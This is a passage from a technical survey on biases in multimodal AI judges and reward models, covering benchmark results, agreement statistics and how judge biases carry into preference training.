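The order of the clips affects a judge less when the words are enough to decide the comparison. In *AudioJudge*, GPT-4o-Audio kept 89.8% of its verdicts on spoken chatbot answers when the order was swapped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 87.4%. When comparing speaking rate, however, GPT-4o-Audio called the second clip faster in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. Its position bias also grew as the clips became closer in quality.

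Training a model specifically to judge speech doesn't remove position bias. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, SpeechJudge's accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the right clip came second than when it came first. However, SpeechJudge learned to compare overall naturalness, while this benchmark tests judgments about particular features of delivery.

### Louder, richer and happier speech

Recordings have features that text lacks, and some can sway a judge without making the speech better. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed one such feature at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models trained to assess speech compared each pair of clips in both orders. Fifteen people compared a sample of the same pairs. The table shows how often each group preferred the first-named version, with a tie counted as half.

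| Comparison | Judges (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, or original | 58 | 61 |
| Richer wording, or concise | 71 | 55 |
| Happy, or neutral | 53 | 41 |
| Sad, or neutral | 40 | 22 |

Huo and colleagues treat the preference for louder speech as a bias because the recordings were otherwise identical. But human raters showed it at least as strongly, so comparing the judge with them won't expose it. Evaluators can avoid this bias by setting all clips to the same loudness before judging.

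The preference for richer wording is a clearer case of judges differing from people. The judges were supposed to assess the speech, and the concise sentence was a simplified version of the richer one with the same meaning. Duration did not explain the effect. Judges preferred the concise clip padded with silence to the original only 41% of the time, and a clip that repeated the concise sentence only 46% of the time. Richer wording still won 70% of comparisons with a padded clip of equal length. This resembles the informativeness bias of image judges, although here the extra wording contained no false claims.

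The human figures come from only 60 pairs, 12 of them for loudness, so small differences between people and judges mean little. The gap for happy speech is more notable, as people leaned towards the neutral version while three of the five judges clearly favoured the happy one. People also penalised sad delivery more than the judges did.

Scoring the clips separately often hid these effects. SQ-LLM, one of the open judges, gave a clip the same score before and after the change in loudness, but favoured the louder version in direct comparison. The judges' explanations were little help in finding the cause because they relied on general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody". Explanations from UniSRM, another open judge, never mentioned loudness.

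### Judges for every medium

Two separate benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench, and their scores aren't comparable. Both test models that act as reward models across several media.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduced the earlier benchmark. It has 3,725 pairs of responses covering nine tasks in text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The judge sees the 3D objects as pictures from several angles. Each pair comes with a written criterion, so the better response depends on what a particular user wants. Three doctoral students labelled the pairs, and the researchers discarded those on which the labels conflicted. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably leaves out some of the hardest pairs.

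With ties allowed, the best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5%, and the open Gemma 3 27B scored 65.1%. Models did especially poorly on audio generated from text, 3D objects and image editing. Jin and colleagues trained a reward model that scored 65.4% with ties and 73.7% without. Its 317,000 training pairs cover written answers to text and images, as well as images and videos generated from text, but no audio tasks, so any skill it has in judging audio must come from its base model or carry over from the other media.

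The other benchmark comes from *Omni-RewardBench*, which Chan, Zhou and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They labelled the data automatically and had people verify it, then tested more than 20 models on text, audio and visual inputs. They report three common failures: misperceiving the input, letting one medium dominate the others, and failing to combine evidence from several media.

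Chan and colleagues also checked whether scores on the benchmark predict performance elsewhere. The scores' correlation with later performance was 0.94 on data similar to the benchmark's and 0.72 on different data. Shared variation therefore fell from about 88% to 52%, so the benchmark is a weaker guide for developers whose tasks differ from those it covers.

Because labelled preferences for audio and video are scarce, some researchers train judges such as Flex-Judge on text alone and rely on the base model to interpret images and sound. In the earlier test with altered visual details, Flex-Judge's image version made fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and further training on visual errors improved it again. Training on text can therefore produce a usable judge of images, but it leaves errors that visual examples can correct. The test didn't include sound, where many models have trouble detecting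 the relevant difference, and text examples can't teach them to detect it.

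## What agreement with human raters shows

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same items. If the two match often enough, developers replace the raters with the judge. The agreement rate depends heavily on how researchers count matches and which items they keep.

### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human raters give the same verdict. It includes matches that happen by luck. When each of two responses is better half the time, a coin toss agrees with people on 50% of pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

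κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with human raters 65% of the time has a kappa of (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, which means its improvement over chance is 30% of the maximum possible.

Chance agreement depends on how often the human raters and the judge give each verdict. If people prefer the second response in 90% of pairs and a judge always picks the second, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

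For pointwise scores, researchers usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human ones and about 0 when they are unrelated. Correlation does not measure leniency, so a judge that adds one point to every human score has a correlation of 1 even though it never gives the same score as the raters. The extra point does not change how responses rank, but a developer who keeps every response that the judge scores at least 4 would also keep those that the raters scored 3.

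### Ties, disputed pairs and averages

Allowing ties lowers raw agreement because the judge has more ways to disagree with people. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4V agreed with people on 63.6% of pairs with ties included and 77.3% without them. Suppose people and the judge each call a tie 20% of the time and split their other verdicts evenly. Chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and 63.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. On a balanced two-way choice, about 72% agreement would give the same kappa.

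The treatment of ties can also change which judge looks better. With ties included, Google's Gemini scored 50.9% and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 46.0%. Without ties, LLaVA scored higher, at 64.8% to Gemini's 61.5%. Gemini couldn't process one of the 14 datasets, but the order still reverses when both models' scores exclude that dataset.

Researchers often drop pairs on which the human raters disagree, because these have no clear right answer. Some also drop pairs that judges find easy. An invented set of 100 pairs shows the combined effect:

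| Type of pair | Number | Judge matches the raters (%) | Another person matches the raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 30 | 95 | 95 |
| Clear to people, hard for the judge | 40 | 75 | 95 |
| People are split | 30 | 55 | 60 |

Over all 100 pairs, the judge scores 75% and the other person 84.5%. If researchers keep only the middle group, the scores are 75% and 95%. The gap more than doubles, even though the judge and the people are the same.

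Averaging results for each system can make a weak judge look excellent. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70% of 1,000 pairs of outputs, and a judge agrees with them on only 65% of pairs, with random errors. The judge picks A in 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 56% of pairs, so it will almost certainly rank A first, as people do.

Biased errors don't cancel out in this way. Suppose a second judge picks B in every pair that B should win, but also in a third of the pairs that A should win, because B writes longer answers. This judge matches people on 77% of pairs, far more than the first judge. But it picks A in only 47% of them, so it ranks the systems in the wrong order.

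Some measures are stricter than pair accuracy. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a paper on training multimodal reward models, describes a benchmark measure that credits a judge only if it ranks every pair of responses to a prompt correctly. If each prompt had three pairs and errors were independent, a judge that ranked 75% of pairs correctly would score 42%.

### GPT-4V on the first benchmark

Chen and colleagues published their benchmark in early 2024. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs and about 17,000 responses from six models. Six of the researchers labelled the responses and were instructed to ignore length, position and model names. The last column of the table shows how far a judge's ranking of several responses was from the human ranking, where 0 means the two were identical.

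| Judge | Correlation of scores | Pairs, with ties (%) | Pairs, without ties (%) | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6 | 77.3 | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 50.9 | 61.5 | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.225 | 38.4 | 50.4 | 0.597 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 46.0 | 64.8 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 43.8 | 64.4 | 0.486 |

GPT-4V agreed most closely with human raters in every format, but it was much better at comparing responses than at scoring them. Its scores had a correlation of 0.490 with human scores, so the two shared only about a quarter of their variation. Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and rarely used the lowest scores.

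The same study found several biases. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own responses. After GPT-4 lengthened some answers without changing their intent, GPT-4V scored them 0.6 points higher on average and Gemini scored them 0.75 points higher, on a five-point scale. When the ranking prompt contained the example "ABCD", LLaVA returned that order in 88.2% of its responses.

Agreement on pairs was also a weak test of whether the judge needed the image. In a sample of about a tenth of the pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of non-tied pairs when it had neither the image nor a description of it, and on 87.8% when it had a detailed written description. Scores were a more sensitive test, as the description raised the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores from 0.299 to 0.435.

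Chen and colleagues also showed people the judges' verdicts and asked whether they agreed. People accepted 70% of GPT-4V's scores and 68% of Gemini's, even though GPT-4V's were much closer to the scores people had given independently. People who see a verdict first may find it reasonable even if they would have chosen a different one, so this is a weaker test than comparing independent verdicts.

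Fewer errors in a judge's reasoning didn't guarantee more agreement with human raters. With three reasoning steps added to the prompt, the judges' analyses contained fewer hallucinations, but GPT-4V's agreement on pairs with ties fell from 68.3% to 56.3% on ten of the datasets.

### VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

Later benchmarks used harder pairs or more careful labels. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested 16 models on cases chosen to be difficult. GPT-4o scored 65.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2%, according to figures quoted in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

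VL-RewardBench reports both overall accuracy and the average accuracy across task types, and the two can differ widely. Li and colleagues built a small scorer on top of a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, higher than GPT-4o's, but its average across task types was 64.9%. It was right on 81.0% of hallucination pairs but only 47.5% of general pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

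For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) assembled 5,211 pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. They hired experts at $250 an hour to label the long responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 72.0%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 71.5%.

Most of that 72% doesn't measure human taste, because more than half of the pairs have labels from existing answer keys or reference code, and in knowledge and mathematics the experts only checked the reasoning behind answers already known to be right. People chose between two responses that were both correct or both incorrect in only 654 pairs (13%). On these pairs, the small Llama-3.2-11B scored 65.8%, close to GPT-4o's 69.0%, although it trailed by 19 points overall. A developer who wants to predict human preferences would learn more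 from the scores on these pairs than from the overall scores.

One group of 508 pairs uses questions such as whether the person in a picture is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". A judge biased toward that answer can therefore score well on these pairs. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) leaves out the safety items for this reason.

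Li and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter scorer got 99.8% of the safety items right, while their 8-billion-parameter scorer got 18.7%. They attribute the gap to length, since one scorer preferred longer text and the other preferred shorter text. The smaller scorer led the benchmark by 70.8% to 65.9%, but without the safety items the larger one would lead by about 72% to 67%.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

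*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) extends the tests to responses that contain images. It has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing responses that interleave text and images, and reasoning about images. The responses come from 23 models and tool-using agents.

One text-to-image prompt describes a road sign with a list of destinations. Human raters preferred the picture from Google's Imagen 4, because the other picture had words on the wrong sign and "museum" misspelled as "MUSEM". GPT-4o treated the signs as similar and chose the picture with the misspelling for its more attractive sky.

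For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues filtered the pairs twice. Nine AI judges compared each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts, and the researchers dropped any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, who didn't know which model had written which response, then rated the remaining pairs. The researchers removed pairs whose ratings varied widely, averaged too close to the middle of the scale, or were mostly ties. They kept 3,000 of the roughly 5,900 rated pairs.

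The reasoning pairs needed a different procedure because their questions have right answers. All three annotators had to find the preferred response correct and free of major reasoning errors. The rejected response either had the wrong answer or reached the right one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

| Judge | Text to image (%) | Editing (%) | Interleaved (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
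|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Hu and colleagues report human agreement above 90%. When the two options are equally likely, that is a kappa above 0.80, compared with 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.19 for GPT-4o. Their pairs are much harder than those on which GPT-4V reached 77% in 2024, so GPT-4o's 60% doesn't mean that judges had become worse.

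The two filters also widen the gap between people and judges, as in the invented example, because one removes pairs that judges find easy and the other removes pairs that people find hard. The gap shows that judges miss many differences that are clear to people, but it would be smaller on an ordinary sample of responses.

The first filter also drops pairs on which nearly all nine judges chose the wrong response, before any annotator sees them. These pairs would be the best evidence of a bias the judges share. Hu and colleagues argue that the filter removes only near-trivial cases because the judges are varied and the threshold is high. But Kohli and Bugaud found that unrelated models often make the same mistakes, so using varied judges gives limited protection.

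Where the researchers used the filter, it left only pairs on which the nine judges didn't all agree, which limits their average score. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't one of the nine, which may have helped it. But this can't explain its whole lead, because its largest margin over GPT-5, 9.3 points, was on reasoning, where the filter wasn't used.

Random error explains little of the judges' disagreement with people. A majority vote of nine runs improved four of the GPT and Gemini models by only 0.8 to 1.2 points and didn't improve the Qwen3-VL models.

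Judges did worse when both responses came from the same model. In text-to-image comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on same-model pairs and 79.7% on pairs from different models. Developers who build preference data often have one model answer each prompt several times, as Xiong and colleagues did, so the lower figure is the better guide to the quality of their labels.

A model's agreement with human raters can also decline as image generators improve. ImageReward, a reward model from 2023 trained on human preferences, scored only 54.0% on text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models learned from the output of much older generators and have trouble with newer images.

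### Scores since Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, and newer general-purpose models may well do better. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, March 2026) reported 77.0% for a judge trained from an open Qwen3-VL model. The paper describes this as surpassing Gemini 3 Pro, but the margin is 0.7 points, about the standard error of each score, and the result comes from the judge's own developers.

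Still, the judge matched Gemini 3 Pro while using only 3 billion parameters at a time. It first describes the images, then extracts claims from the responses and checks each one against its description. Training rewarded it for choosing the same response after the two swapped places. Before the researchers added this reward, the model picked response A about twice as often as B.

They also tested the untrained model on a sample of editing and reasoning pairs with the wrong images or a grey square, and its accuracy fell towards chance. Agreement on these pairs is therefore better evidence that a judge uses the images than GPT-4V's agreement was in 2024.

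More recent judges, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, did well in the image-editing audit by Huang and colleagues. But the audit's accuracy figures can't be compared with scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2, because they come from different pairs and exclude cases where the judge declared a tie.

### A preference for responses with images

In 297 of the reasoning pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, one response contains an image and the other contains only text. The table combines Hu and colleagues' results for the two kinds of error.

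| Judge | Right when the better response has an image (%) | Right when the better response is text only (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 12.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 18.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 | 88.2 | 38.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5 | 30.5 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 52.9 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 70.3 | 16.1 |

Hu and colleagues report a gap of 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which matches the gap for only one of the two kinds of error. Either way, Gemini 3 Pro has the smallest gap in the table.

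As with misleading pairs, difficulty alone can't explain scores far below 50%, such as GPT-4.1's 12.4%. The judges must prefer something about the responses with images, though it may not be the images themselves. Tool-using agents wrote many of these responses, drawing on the picture as they worked, so their reasoning may also look more thorough. Deleting the images but keeping the text would help separate the two explanations.

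A bias this large barely affects the overall score because only 153 of the benchmark's 4,000 pairs have a better response that is text only and a worse one with an image. If GPT-5 had been as accurate on these pairs as on pairs where only the better response has an image, its reasoning score would have risen by about 7.5 points and its average over the four tasks by about 1.9. When a developer compares a model that draws diagrams with one that doesn't, the same bias could affect every pair.

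### Picking the best of several responses

Developers also use judges to choose the best of several responses to a prompt, a method called best-of-N selection. Hu and colleagues tested whether judges' benchmark scores predict how well they do this. Two models per task wrote eight responses to each prompt, and seven judges each picked a winner through a knockout tournament. The correlation between a judge's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was above 0.8 on every task and for both models. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems from 32% to 45%.

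This is good evidence that the benchmark separates strong judges from weak ones. But some of the quality measures rely on model judges, so the researchers excluded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as selectors. If the remaining judges share a bias with the evaluator, that bias may raise their scores.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found in October 2026 that benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much their small scorers helped when picking from 16 responses. On hard questions where the most common answer was often wrong, their 2-billion-parameter scorer beat a majority vote by 10.8 points and their 8-billion-parameter scorer beat it by 7.2, although the larger scorer was more accurate on VL-RewardBench.

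They then trained a scorer on the mistakes of the models whose responses it would later rank. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the earlier two. Yet the share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower among those it picked than among the generators' default captions, an improvement the earlier scorers did not bring. The same check for absent objects supplied training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other visual errors.

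The two studies are compatible because Hu and colleagues compared general-purpose judges of very different ability, while the scorers in the second study were within seven points of one another on VL-RewardBench. Benchmark accuracy can rule out a poor judge, but a lead of a few points is a weak reason to choose one judge over another for a particular job.

### How far people agree with one another

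People often disagree about responses, and how much they disagree depends on what they are asked to decide. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench*, some annotators marked responses down over details they couldn't verify from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

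That 75% unanimity rate corresponds to much higher numbers on other measures of agreement. When three people give yes-or-no verdicts and aren't unanimous, two agree and one differs, so one of the three pairs agrees. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree 0.75 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 83% of the time. An annotator picked at random would match the majority 0.75 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 92% of the time, partly because the majority includes that annotator's own vote. Because of that overlap, even three people who answered by tossing coins would each match their majority 75% of the time.

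A judge can also agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with a single rater on 90% and with the majority vote of three raters on 97%. In the text study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often than humans agreed with each other, but this isn't evidence that it judged better than the experts.

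People can agree far less when nobody filters the items. The three raters in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28. Such labels can't establish that a judge is accurate, because even a perfect judge would often disagree with them.

Raters can also agree because they share a bias, such as the preference for longer answers in *WildVision* or for louder speech in Huo and colleagues' study. Adding more raters would reduce random error in these labels but not the shared bias. Researchers who label their own benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did, may share a bias too.

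### What high agreement permits

High agreement supports using a judge on items similar to those in the test, with the same prompt and criteria. The judging prompts in Multimodal RewardBench 2 closely follow the annotators' instructions, so a developer who uses a vaguer prompt may get less agreement from the same model.

Agreement alone can't rule out a serious bias. A judge that matches people on 90% of items may be wrong about every item of one kind, if that kind makes up the other 10%. To find such a bias, a developer can split the human-labelled pairs by any suspected feature, as with length and detail. This requires enough pairs where people chose the response with the feature and enough where they rejected it. With 50 pairs in each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups is up to 10 points, so the test would detect GPT-5's preference for images but could easily miss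 Gemini 3 Pro's.

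## How biased labels pass into preference data and trained models

A judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs may be nearly harmless as a source of training labels if its errors are random, but it may do lasting damage if they lean in one direction.

### Random flips and a constant bonus

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and the labelling process flips a share e of the labels at random. A gets the label when people prefer it and the label survives, or when people prefer B and the label flips:

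Observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 80% of people prefer response A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, A still receives 68% of the labels. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so the preferred response stays ahead as long as e is below one half. Detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many in this example.

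Now suppose the judge adds a bonus b to any response with a certain feature, such as extra detail. If r is a response's true reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

P(judge picks the featured response) = σ(r(featured) − r(plain) + b)

With b = 0.5, the judge picks the featured response in 62% of equally good pairs. The labels don't separate this bonus from quality, so a reward model fits them best by scoring the featured response r + b. More labels make the estimate of r + b more precise but don't remove b.

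The bonus can also reverse a preference. If the plain response is better by 0.3, people prefer it 57% of the time, but the judge picks the one with the feature 55% of the time.

### What training does with the bonus

Training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability. Training then maximises:

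Average reward − t × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − t × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) to be the same for every response to the prompt, so π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / t). For two equally good responses, only the bonus differs:

New odds of featured to plain = old odds × exp(b / t)

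With b = 0.5, the odds rise 2.7-fold at t = 0.5 and 148-fold at t = 0.1. If all responses are equally good and 10% of the starting model's responses have the feature, that share rises to 23% at t = 0.5 and 94% at t = 0.1.

DPO leads to the same result because it fits t times the change in log odds directly to the labels. DPO papers usually write the strength t as β, and 0.1 is a common value. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it in training models to make fewer false claims about images, and *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used it in training models that handle text, images, audio and video.

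Raising t weakens the influence of both bias and quality, so it doesn't separate them. At any t, training favours the response with the feature over a plain one that is better by less than b.

These figures describe the optimum implied by the labels and do not predict the result of a real training run. The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same in every pair, that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the data cover enough comparisons and that training reaches the optimum exactly. In practice, developers stop training after a few passes through the data, and a network can rarely change one feature of its responses without changing others. A real judge's bonus probably also varies with how hard the responses are to check.

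The random-flip model is also idealised, because real errors cluster on close pairs. Even with uniform flips, the Bradley-Terry formula fits only approximately when there are more than two responses. If A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, the formula implies that A beats C 94% of the time. Flipping 20% of labels at random lowers the first two rates to 68% and the third to 76%. But the formula implies 82% for A over C when the first two rates are 68%, so a reward model based on it cannot match all three rates exactly.

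### When position bias is noise

Position bias can act in either of these ways. When the order is random, chance determines 30 of every 100 labels from the hypothetical judge in the section on order, which is equivalent to flipping 15% of labels at random.

If one model's responses always come first, the judge picks that model in 59% of equally good pairs. This is equivalent to a reward bonus of log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36, which multiplies the odds 38-fold at t = 0.1. The reward model isn't given the order, so it learns to reward whatever distinguishes that model's responses, such as their length, formatting or frequent phrases.

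Randomising the order of the responses turns position bias into noise, and swapping the order removes it. Neither method works for biases related to length or detail, because length and detail are properties of the responses and enter training with them.

### Four datasets and their labels

Published datasets differ in how well they guard against these errors. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie et al., 2024) used GPT-4V to rate answers about images. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong et al., 2025) used people to label conversations that mix text and pictures. The table compares these two datasets with the data from RLAIF-V and Align Anything.

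| Dataset | Labeller | Control of order | Labeller's own outputs among the candidates | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V | None described | Yes | 76% agreement on 200 pairs |
| RLAIF-V | Open models | Not needed, since the labeller scores claims singly | Only in one version, where all candidates are its own | Preferred answer at least as good in 96.7% of pairs |
| Align Anything | People together with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro | None described | Yes, for some tasks | 64% to 74% agreement on 100 pairs per task |
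| InterMT | People | Not given in the main text | No model labeller | Second round of human review |

For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues drew at least four models at random from a pool of twelve to answer each of about 82,400 instructions. GPT-4V rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The researchers averaged the three ratings and turned the differences into 399,400 preference pairs. To save money, they put four answers into each request to GPT-4V. Position bias mostly added noise if the answers stood in the order of the random draw, but it raised some models' ratings if the models had fixed places.

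GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models. It gave its own answers an average score of 4.70 and those of the next-highest model 3.95. Much of that lead probably reflects better answers, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V's role as labeller may have contributed.

In the human check, GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of pairs, exactly as often as people agreed with one another. If all errors were random and independent, GPT-4V and each person would be right on about 86% of pairs, a tolerable flip rate of 14%. But the check doesn't establish that the errors were random. If answers were drawn evenly across models, only about 33 of the 200 pairs included one from GPT-4V, so a moderate preference for its own answers could easily go unnoticed.

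In one published example of a biased label, GPT-4V scored two answers to a question about the main objects in a picture of cattle in a barn. One answer named a cow and a calf in 17 words. The other rambled for about 200 words, speculating about feeding equipment and more cattle behind the windows. GPT-4V identified the long answer's false claim that the picture was black and white, but still gave it 4 for helpfulness. It gave the short answer 1 because it detected no calf. All the human annotators preferred the short answer and found invented details in the long one. Training a model with DPO on GPT-4V's ranking of this pair makes the long answer more probable.

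### Designing the bias out

RLAIF-V avoids several of these problems. Yu and colleagues have one model answer the same prompt several times, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model splits each answer into individual claims. The labeller, an open vision-language model, then answers a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. An answer loses one point for every claim the labeller rejects. The labeller never sees two answers together, so it can't favour the one shown first.

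Counting rejected claims creates another bias, which tends to favour shorter answers. If the labeller wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a faultless answer with ten claims loses half a point on average, and one with twenty loses a full point. To counter this, the researchers drop pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word. This balances length over the whole dataset but not within each pair.

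In one version, a 12-billion-parameter model called OmniLMM labels its own answers. All the candidates are its own, so it can't favour them over another model's, but it can still repeat its misreading of an image when it labels them.

RLAIF-V's labels scored much higher in a human check than VLFeedback's, but the RLAIF-V check used a looser measure, which counts a pair as correct if the preferred answer is at least as good as the other. VLFeedback's labels scored 92.3% on that measure, against 76% in VLFeedback's own check. The RLAIF-V check may also have used a small sample. Three of the four figures that Yu and colleagues report (96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%) match 29, 27 and 20 pairs out of 30.

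### Datasets for several media

People and models together labelled Align Anything, a dataset for any-to-any models that covers eight tasks. GPT-4o helped label text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped with audio and video. GPT-4o also supplied some of the answers to questions about images, and Gemini supplied some of the answers about video and audio. For images, video and audio generated from text, the candidates came from other models, so neither GPT-4o nor Gemini had outputs of its own to favour.

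One of the labelling criteria is "information richness", which rewards thorough and detailed responses. Because a preference label doesn't record why a response was preferred, a model trained on these labels may learn to add detail whether or not it is accurate.

Ji and colleagues found that agreement fell as they added media. In their check with ten annotators, agreement was 73.2% for text alone and 58.7% for audio generated from text. Adding written critiques and suggestions to the labels raised these figures to 74.1% and 64.3%. If the remaining disagreement is random, 64.3% agreement means that each verdict is right about 77% of the time and that the labels preserve just over half of a response's true lead.

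InterMT relies on human labels for about 32,500 comparisons, but models shaped what the annotators saw. Software agents wrote the conversations, using tools to generate, edit or retrieve images. For each question, the agents produced more than ten candidate responses, and the workflow typically kept two to four. Automatic filters then removed low-quality images and conversations. If those steps favoured a certain style, the annotators could choose only among responses in that style.

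People's ratings on one criterion may also influence their ratings on another. Ratings for image quality and for the match between image and text correlated at up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to perceive each medium clearly before they can judge how the two fit together. Alternatively, an attractive picture may make people more generous when they rate how well it fits the text.

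The researchers had several commercial models rate the same material. The models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and clearly less often on whole conversations. The researchers advise against replacing human labellers for now.

### Reward models that learn to ignore the image

Label bias is one source of misleading patterns in preference data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (ICML 2025) studied what reward models learn from such patterns, using models trained from InternVL2-8B on three datasets: VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the dataset a model was trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on its own data and as low as 47.8% on the others.

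The images contributed little to the high scores. Reward models trained and tested on the same dataset without images scored only 1.2 points lower. They had learned text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the label in one dataset but not in another.

The researchers measured how much the ordinary reward models relied on these shortcuts by splitting each unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. On average, the ordinary models' accuracy was 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong.

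The text-only models lost little accuracy when the researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, so length wasn't the only shortcut. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, often about things the question didn't ask about. A reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant details whether or not they are false.

Only VLFeedback's labels come from a model. RLHF-V's come from people, and POVID's come from the way it constructs the wrong answers. The study therefore shows how a reward model learns regularities in its labels, whatever their origin, but it doesn't measure how much harm a judge's bias causes.

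Its remedy trains a text-only twin alongside the main reward model. For each pair, L is the main model's loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability, and Lₜ is the twin's loss. The pair's weight in training is:

Weight = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ)

Suppose the main model gives the correct label a probability of 80%. The pair gets a weight of 0.19 if the twin gives that label 95%, and 0.84 if the twin gives it 30%. A pair whose label is hard to predict from the text alone therefore counts about four and a half times as much. Developers discard the twin after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run.

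Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, to 90.2%. The researchers then had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o scored the picks on two benchmarks of open-ended questions about images, among others:

| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet, standard | MM-Vet, reweighted | LLaVA-Bench, standard | LLaVA-Bench, reweighted |
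|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 44.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 |

Without any selection, the model scored 43.4 on MM-Vet and 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench. Standard training on RLHF-V produced a reward model whose selected responses scored lower than this on MM-Vet, and standard training on POVID did the same on LLaVA-Bench. Reweighting corrected both problems, though a bias shared with GPT-4o could have influenced these scores.

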